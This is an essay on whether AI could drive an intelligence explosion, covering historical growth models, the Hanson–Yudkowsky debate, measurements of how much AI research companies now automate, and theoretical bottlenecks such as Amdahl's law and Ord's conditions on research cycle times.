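$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by about 46% and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take a little over three times as long as the first. In his full model, which includes shocks, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

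Roodman knows that this is impossible and takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used a similar method to calculate that world population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds that output per person in the richest countries has also grown steadily, by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

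It is hard to tell whether growth has moved through separate modes or accelerated smoothly. In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant argues that a model with three modes has more adjustable parameters, so it must fit the data better to be equally believable. But Roodman's model, fitted to data up to 1700, gives only about a 10% chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820, which is some evidence for a distinct jump. Either way, growth has sped up enormously at least once. However, the record covers people and goods, so it is only indirect evidence about the growth of knowledge.

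### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher whose institute then hoped to build an AI that could improve itself. Both expected machine intelligence to bring extremely fast growth. They disagreed about whether one AI could get ahead of everyone else or the whole economy would speed up together.

Yudkowsky saw evolution, brains and science as a series. Natural selection built brains but could not improve its own method. Brains could find good designs much faster, and people later used their brains to develop science, a better way to find ideas. But scientists still think with the brains evolution gave them. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would remove this limit, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky thought a single system might go far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours.

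In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines two observers on the early Earth who have never seen intelligence. One predicts that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries. The other finds this absurd, because evolution has always needed hundreds of thousands of years. The first explains that brains can use abstraction to infer from a few tests which untested designs are likely to work, while evolution has to try them all. Yudkowsky wanted readers to notice that a sensible observer would have dismissed the rise of humans as well, though he admitted that the story proved nothing about AI.

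Hanson thought that large advances usually consist of many small ones. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he argued that most small gains come from people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. A spectacular improvement to one part of a tractor does little for the whole tractor, and the same is true of an industry or an economy. He therefore doubted that one machine could go through a series of breakthroughs unnoticed. He still expected rapid growth once machines could do most human mental work, because manufacturers can copy a machine far faster than parents and schools can produce a worker.

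Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one AI developer's discoveries would spread to others. A comment on *Surprised by Brains* observes that early humans kept their advantage over chimpanzees because useful genes do not pass between species. Among people, ideas spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how far any inventor can get ahead. Yudkowsky expected AI to be more like the case of humans and chimpanzees, because he thought AI systems would have such different designs that an improvement to one would be useless to another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for cars and computers, so that developers could share improvements.

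Hanson has been more accurate on this point so far. Most leading systems are now neural networks based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and a better way to train one often helps with others. Yudkowsky had also guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. Progress since then has instead relied on enormous increases in computing power, and no small team with a brilliant idea has overtaken the world.

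Hanson made mistakes too. He had high hopes for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which Yudkowsky rightly expected to fail as a route to general intelligence. Hanson also thought engineers would probably copy a human brain in software before they could design an AI of similar ability. Nobody has come close to copying a human brain, but AI systems built in other ways already carry out research tasks.

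The two men also disagreed about how much AI would need from human culture. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learnt the board game Go without studying any human games, and after three days of playing against itself it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as support for his view that a good design can do without centuries of human learning. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and general-purpose language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better.

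The central question remains open because no AI has yet redesigned itself without substantial human help. METR estimated a speed-up at Anthropic, mostly due to the company's own AI, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that a better improver changes the pace. But this change took a year, at a company with huge computing resources and strong competitors, which is closer to what Hanson described than to a machine that leaves everyone behind in a week.

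### Smarter individuals or better learners

The debate draws on an older question about why humans came to dominate other animals. Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, emphasises the ability to reason about cause and effect, together with language and cooperation. A person can work out how to trap an animal that has never encountered a trap, whereas the animal's species would need generations to evolve a defence. Henrich and his colleagues put more weight on social learning and the cultural ratchet.

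What happened to explorers who lacked local knowledge is good evidence for Henrich's side. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers gathered nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha ate, but probably did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe, and they grew weaker as they ate it. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

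Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at most problems about space, quantities and causes, but they were far better at learning a solution from a demonstration. The demonstrators were human, which may have favoured the children. Adults also reason much better than two-year-olds, although some of that ability comes from what they have learnt from others.

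The timing of growth also suggests that social learning explains the later accelerations. People had brains of about the modern size long before anyone farmed, so larger brains cannot explain why growth sped up with farming or industry. They may still explain how cumulative culture began, since learners need considerable intelligence to understand what a teacher is trying to do. A chimpanzee raised by people does not learn to read or build a kayak. The two explanations therefore overlap, and natural selection probably favoured better learners once there was more worth learning.

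If human success came mainly from smarter individuals, a modest change to an AI's design might produce a very large gain in ability, as a few million years of evolution did in humans. The first developer to find that change could get far ahead. If success came mainly from social learning, a brilliant AI working alone would have a much smaller advantage. Hanson once argued that people with improved brains, left in a forest without modern culture, would still lose to ordinary people with modern culture. The AI researcher François Chollet has used a similar argument against an intelligence explosion.

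The social explanation does not guarantee gradual progress, though. The advantage human ancestors gained from learning from others also grew from slight to overwhelming in a short time by evolutionary standards. An AI that crossed a similar threshold might absorb existing human knowledge very quickly, but that speed would be a poor guide to how fast it could discover new things.

### Must the next leap be social?

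Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers affiliated with Google, go further than Henrich. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they claim that every earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit of thought and was "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware". They use the term for any great step in the history of intelligence, however slow. Their examples are primate groups, human language, and the institutions that grew up around writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for instance, did not need to understand the economy his records helped run. The three researchers expect the next leap to come from large societies of people and AI agents, not from a single vast mind.

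The scribe example is convincing, but the primate example contradicts the general claim. It relies on the theory that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, which are an upgrade to individual hardware. That theory is also disputed. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

Even if every past leap had been social, the next one might not be. People could not enlarge their own brains, so they mainly overcame the limits of one person's thinking by cooperating. AI developers can cooperate too, but they can also train a larger model or change its design. Evans and colleagues make their forecast conditional on AI following the path of earlier transitions.

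They report some more direct evidence from earlier work, in which models trained to reason through hard problems began to produce something like a debate, raising different points of view and using each to question and check the others. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate. This suggests that disagreement is useful for reasoning, but the debate took place inside a single model, so Yudkowsky could count it as one mind getting better at thinking.

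A leap made by many agents could also be very fast. Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles within weeks, assuming a society of machines that trade and learn from one another, with no single system in charge.

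## How an AI research cycle works and how fast it runs

AI agents already do some of the work at every stage of AI research. Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn more from the same texts if it were trained on the easy ones first. The team decides whether the idea is worth testing, writes code that sorts the texts, trains one small model on sorted texts and another on unsorted ones, and compares the two. If sorting helps, the team uses it to train the next large model.

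### From a question to the next model

People still choose most of the questions. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases that Epoch AI devised, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what the agents write. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labor in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. The sessions came from users of all kinds, so they are only indirect evidence about AI researchers.

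Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether Claude could choose the next step in research better than the company's researchers. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

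Agents do most of the coding. Anthropic estimates that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers direct the work and review the code after an automated reviewer has checked it for bugs. In the example, an agent could write the sorting program, and a researcher would check that it put the easy texts first.

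Agents also start, monitor and repair experiments. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had stalled. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

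Scoring can be automatic as well. A program can measure how well each of the two small models predicts texts that neither has seen, and an agent can follow a rule such as "keep the change if the error falls". People choose the measure and decide whether to trust it. They also have to settle conflicts between measures, such as when training on sorted texts makes a model better at mathematics but worse at following instructions.

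The last step, building the improvement into the next model, is the slowest. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a large training run is so expensive that companies save up many changes and introduce them together. People decide whether to start the run. AI research has short cycles inside a long one. An agent's next experiment can build on its last one within minutes, but the agent gets no better at research until a new model replaces it, which usually takes months.

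### Automated search

Some systems repeat the middle steps thousands of times without a person. One of the best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions that scored well and shows them to a language model.
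3. The language model proposes changes.
4. Computers run the new versions and score them.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions and returns to step 2.

Arrow-makers improved their craft through the same process of variation and selection, except that the language model's changes are educated guesses. AlphaEvolve also keeps several populations of programs partly separate, so that the whole search doesn't follow one early success. Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups had the same advantage.

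Anyone can check one of AlphaEvolve's results by working through the algebra. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) by the textbook method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 when applied twice, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. The saving is useful because a computer can split a large matrix into blocks and use the method again at each level.

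Google reports that AlphaEvolve took days to optimize a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models, a job that had taken engineers weeks or months. The new code ran 23% faster but shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the old code had taken up roughly 5% of the training time.

A simple formula shows why such searches can be so fast. Suppose each new version has a chance $p$ of beating the best so far, a test takes time $\tau$, and $N$ computers each test a different version at once. At least one version succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the average time to the next improvement is

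$$T = \frac{\tau}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

The next table uses invented figures, with one version in 200 succeeding.

| Length of one test | 1 computer | 100 computers | 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 17 hours | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One day | 200 days | 2.5 days | 1 day |

More computers shorten the cycle until it is about as long as one test, and after that they make almost no difference. In practice, $p$ also falls as the search uses up the easy improvements. If a person has to judge every version, $N$ can't exceed the number of qualified people available, however many computers the company owns.

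### Anthropic's experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it repeats a test much like AlphaEvolve's task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

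This is strong evidence that Claude has improved at optimising code, though Anthropic designed, ran and reported the test itself. It is weaker evidence about speed, because Anthropic reports how long a person would need but not how long Claude took. The result also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up that real training would get. When METR's agents started from NanoGPT speedrun code that people had already improved more than 70 times, the agents' progress soon levelled off.

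In April 2026 Anthropic also published a more open-ended experiment, in which agents worked on a problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a weak model train a stronger one, and measure success by the share of a gap that the training closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

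The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60%, the ceiling 80% and the result 75%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings and recovered 97%.

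The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 worth of computing, or $22.50 an hour. A company can therefore buy a lot of parallel effort on a problem like this for less than many researchers earn in a couple of months. The experiment does not show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person, because the agents had ten times as many hours as the two researchers, if each researcher worked a 40-hour week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents did well at every step except the last, making the idea work in a real product, because their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

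### How much of the research AI does

The laboratories also try to measure how much of their ordinary work AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal documents and Slack messages and graded its AI research and development from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26% of the work at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached AL5.

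The 26% is Anthropic's estimate of its own progress, and it used its own models to grade the work. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude takes over a quarter of the tasks but they were the quickest ones, research will finish only slightly sooner. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its staff have, which would let them check such figures.

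OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal. The company's next target, set for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher" that would set its own questions and need less supervision.

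The same announcement reports that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for this, since an intern works under direction. But a researcher who has to check on an agent every hour cannot leave it to complete dozens of cycles overnight.

OpenAI also calculates that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total.

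Other measures count what researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what the extra code meant for research. He concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher achieves, though some of his colleagues disagree.

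In March Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to estimate how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more doubtful, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic tried to word its question to exclude such tasks, but people find it hard to imagine how a project would have gone without AI. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and past research in which people misjudged their own gains.

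Outsiders can do little to settle these disagreements. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic has not separated Claude's contribution to the gains from the contributions of more computing power, more data and human research.

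### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure from outside the laboratories. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which in simplified form is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $k$ is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person three hours. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, not how long the AI takes, which may be much shorter, or how long it can run unattended.

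Anthropic reports that the horizon was about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts Sonnet 3.7's horizon at only one hour, but the trend is steep enough that this difference hardly affects it.

The latest values are much less certain. METR puts Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them, and it has few that would take a person several days. When a model passes nearly every task, many different curves fit the results equally well, and $h$ depends on how far the line is extended. If there were only ten very long tasks, one lucky success would change the success rate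 on them by ten percentage points. The method also adds uncertainty, since a correction METR made to its calculations in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

A computer can score the answers to most of METR's tasks. A model could therefore do well at tasks that take a person two days and still fail at a research project of the same length if the project has no agreed answer.

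### Research questions without an automatic score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research of this kind. They took questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent could not look up the answers. One paper studied how to control the personality traits of language models. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as hospital records, is given data unlike the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each question. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate funds for experiments, and access to the web. One or two of each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

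The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised 9 of the study's 11 collaborators, who had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled those of the original teams, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no good method could be found. One of the original authors called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

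AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again, even though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A human team that got such reviews a day or two into a week-long project would probably have tried something else. Fast cycles helped little in these experiments because the agents used them to refine a poor idea.

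The study has important limits. It covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. The core team was already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and have released the reviews and most of the records. They also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not test the strongest systems because Anthropic had limited what its Fable 5 model could do in AI research.

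### Why checking sets the pace

A computer could score every attempt at Anthropic's training-code task, but experts had to read the two papers closely to judge them. Agents also do well in other fields where results are easy to check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent examples, including AI translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux that could give an intruder full control of a computer. Engineers can check the translation by running existing tests on it, and can check a weakness by trying to break in.

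A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language called Lean, but mathematicians have to check proofs written in ordinary prose themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It cautioned that the others could contain errors, and reading those will take mathematicians far longer than the model took to write them.

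Agents might do better at open-ended research if they had a reliable automatic reviewer, which developers could use to train them. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so the study couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. Human review is itself not very consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results suggested that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

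A score that is easy to compute can also lead research in the wrong direction if it measures the real goal poorly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the possibility that AI systems get steadily better at narrow optimisation while improving much less at the wider range of tasks that people value. A company could then see its scores rise every week but have to wait for the next large model to find out how much it had gained.

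How much it matters whether AI agents can choose good research questions depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up research a great deal without being able to choose good questions. Kirgis and colleagues respond that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies fits this description. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would be better evidence than the share of code it wrote.

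## What limits how short a research cycle can become

AI agents speed up some steps of a research cycle far more than others, and the steps they cannot speed up soon take most of the time. Suppose a 100-day cycle consists of 90 days of work such as coding and analysis, and a 10-day training run that nobody can shorten. If agents do the 90 days of work 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days, so the whole cycle takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. Even with infinitely fast agents, the training run would still take 10 days, so the cycle can never be more than 10 times faster.

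Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Amdahl was interested in computers that split a job among many processors. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) notes that the part of a job that has to happen in sequence sets a hard limit on how much parallel work can speed it up.

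In the example, the training run takes up 10% of the original cycle and 92% of the new one. Making the agents ten times faster again would save less than a day, while halving the training run would save five days and make the cycle 17 times faster than the original.

### Steps that have to wait

A training run is hard to shorten because each update to the model starts from the result of the one before. Experiments that need large computers also have to wait for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies often devote much of their computing power to experiments, and also need it to run their AI researchers and train the next model. A shortage of computing power for any of these three uses could slow progress.

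Other delays come from outside the computer. An AI system might propose a new drug in minutes, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered, as they did when they tested streptomycin. Enrolling more patients would make the result more certain, but it wouldn't come any sooner. Plant breeders also have to wait for the harvest, and astronomers who want to observe an eclipse have to wait for the next one.

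The loops through which AI could improve itself range in length from seconds to decades in Ord's examples. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, within seconds. Better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, takes months. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades.

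Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may improve for a while, but the model inside it stays the same. Further gains then depend on the slower loops that produce better models and chips.

### Why an explosion needs ever-shorter cycles

Many economic models of AI progress treat improvement as continuous. If $A$ is capability, they often assume that it grows at a rate of

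$$\dot A = kA^r$$

If $r$ is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's equation for world output has this form, with $r$ of about 1.55.

Ord objects that AI improves in steps. He compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but may be badly wrong when each step takes months.

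Let $A_n$ be capability after $n$ cycles. Each cycle adds an amount that depends on the capability already reached:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If every cycle takes a year and adds the square of current capability, capability that starts at 2 rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after four years. However large the steps are, capability stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of cycles have happened and each added a finite amount. Under the continuous equation $\dot A = A^2$, by contrast, capability with the same starting value reaches infinity after six months.

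Capability can therefore reach infinity in finite time only if the cycles themselves get shorter. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ the amount it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by some date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many ever-smaller steps. It requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a limited time. The second, the boundlessness condition, requires the improvements to add up to more than any fixed amount.

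The Zeno condition requires the total length of all the cycles to be finite, and cycles can shrink towards zero without meeting it. Cycles of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on have no limit to their total length, so capability remains finite at any given date even if each cycle multiplies it by an astronomical number. If the cycles shrink slightly faster, in proportion to $1/n^{1.01}$, their total length is finite, and capability can grow to infinity within that time even if the $n$th cycle adds only $1/n$.

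The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over the research behind this progress, so each doubling also made the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

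$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Ord does not expect this to happen. Faster chips have required more and more researchers and money, and factories need time to produce each new generation. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take almost four years, and each later one takes a month. After five years, computers are about 262,000 times as fast as at the start, an enormous but finite gain.

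A minimum cycle time of this kind leads to the path that Ord finds plausible. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once AI does all the research and the cycles can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually the improvements dwindle and capability levels off, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data. This plateau could be far below the highest intelligence possible.

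This path assumes that each cycle improves capability by a constant proportion until the plateau is near, but nobody has established that it does. The theorem also rules out less than it might seem to, because hardly anyone who uses these models expects capability to become literally infinite. Ord warns that research running ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even without further acceleration. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their cycle times.

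Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. He asks whether an improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next cycle, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If each improvement is $R$ times the size of the last and a cycle takes time $\tau$, the size of the improvements can grow no faster than at a rate of $\ln R/\tau$, however much research goes on. With $R$ at 1.5, it can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year if a cycle takes six months, and about fivefold if a cycle takes three.

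### Why more researchers help less and less

A company that automates research could run millions of AI researchers at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the stepping-on-toes effect in the usual way, by assuming that the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a hundred times as much effort makes progress ten times as fast.

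This formula sets no limit on the speed of progress. At the same value of $\lambda$, a trillion times as much effort would make progress a million times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He imagines a team trying to raise the productivity of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because someone has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

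A company could not skip these rounds by using more chips to try every possible AI model at once. Even if each parameter, or adjustable number, in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, the model would have $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible versions. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

Trammell identifies two obstacles to parallel research. Some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra computers don't shorten that sequence. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and fit their findings together. He calls the tools that help with this "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of a robot factory would be one example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once.

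Whether an intelligence explosion happens, and how quickly, depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, AI progress can accelerate as the standard models predict. If they lag behind that growth but improve faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

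AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large but one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

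Trammell's case is theoretical, and he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. He proposes to test his case by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. This could show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

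### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined a company where each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate.

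Most of the five thought that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so extra labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. Their estimates of the overall effect varied widely:

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Would instead take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
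| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

The bottleneck formula shows roughly what these estimates imply. If the extra labour made everything except the experiments 900 times as fast, a 20-fold overall speed-up would mean that experiments that can't be shortened take up about 5% of research time, while a twofold speed-up would mean they take up about half.

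The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One expected the available improvements to run out unless computing power also grew, while another expected a breakthrough as important as the transformer within three to ten years. These are guesses made in March 2024 by five people the interviewers knew professionally. At that time, agents did not yet write most of the code at companies like Anthropic, so the five were imagining conditions that AI companies can now partly observe.

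*State of play of AI progress*, Interconnects' sceptical reply to the AI 2027 forecast, argues that companies have too little computing power to let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. It adds that much AI research consists of studying data and following hunches, which rapid trial and error against a single score does not replace.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Better planning could save much of the time experiments take. An AI researcher could find bugs before a run starts, stop a failing run early, or test an idea on a smaller model. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about the speed-up, with estimates ranging from 5% to fivefold for eliminating all bugs and from 5% to tenfold for using smaller experiments wherever possible.

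Small experiments can mislead, because some methods work only on large models. One interviewee thought that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3, might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. Simulations can replace slow physical tests, but engineers first need enough real measurements to make the simulations accurate. Another interviewee said that robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control need data from the physical world, and thought that AI systems with plenty of time to think should work on making laboratories produce results faster.

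The share of research that nobody can speed up may also shrink as AI takes over more tasks. If it falls from 10% of the original cycle to 5% and then 2.5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 20-fold and then 40-fold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one of their simulations, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. By Ord's theorem, that could not literally happen unless research cycles also shrank towards zero.

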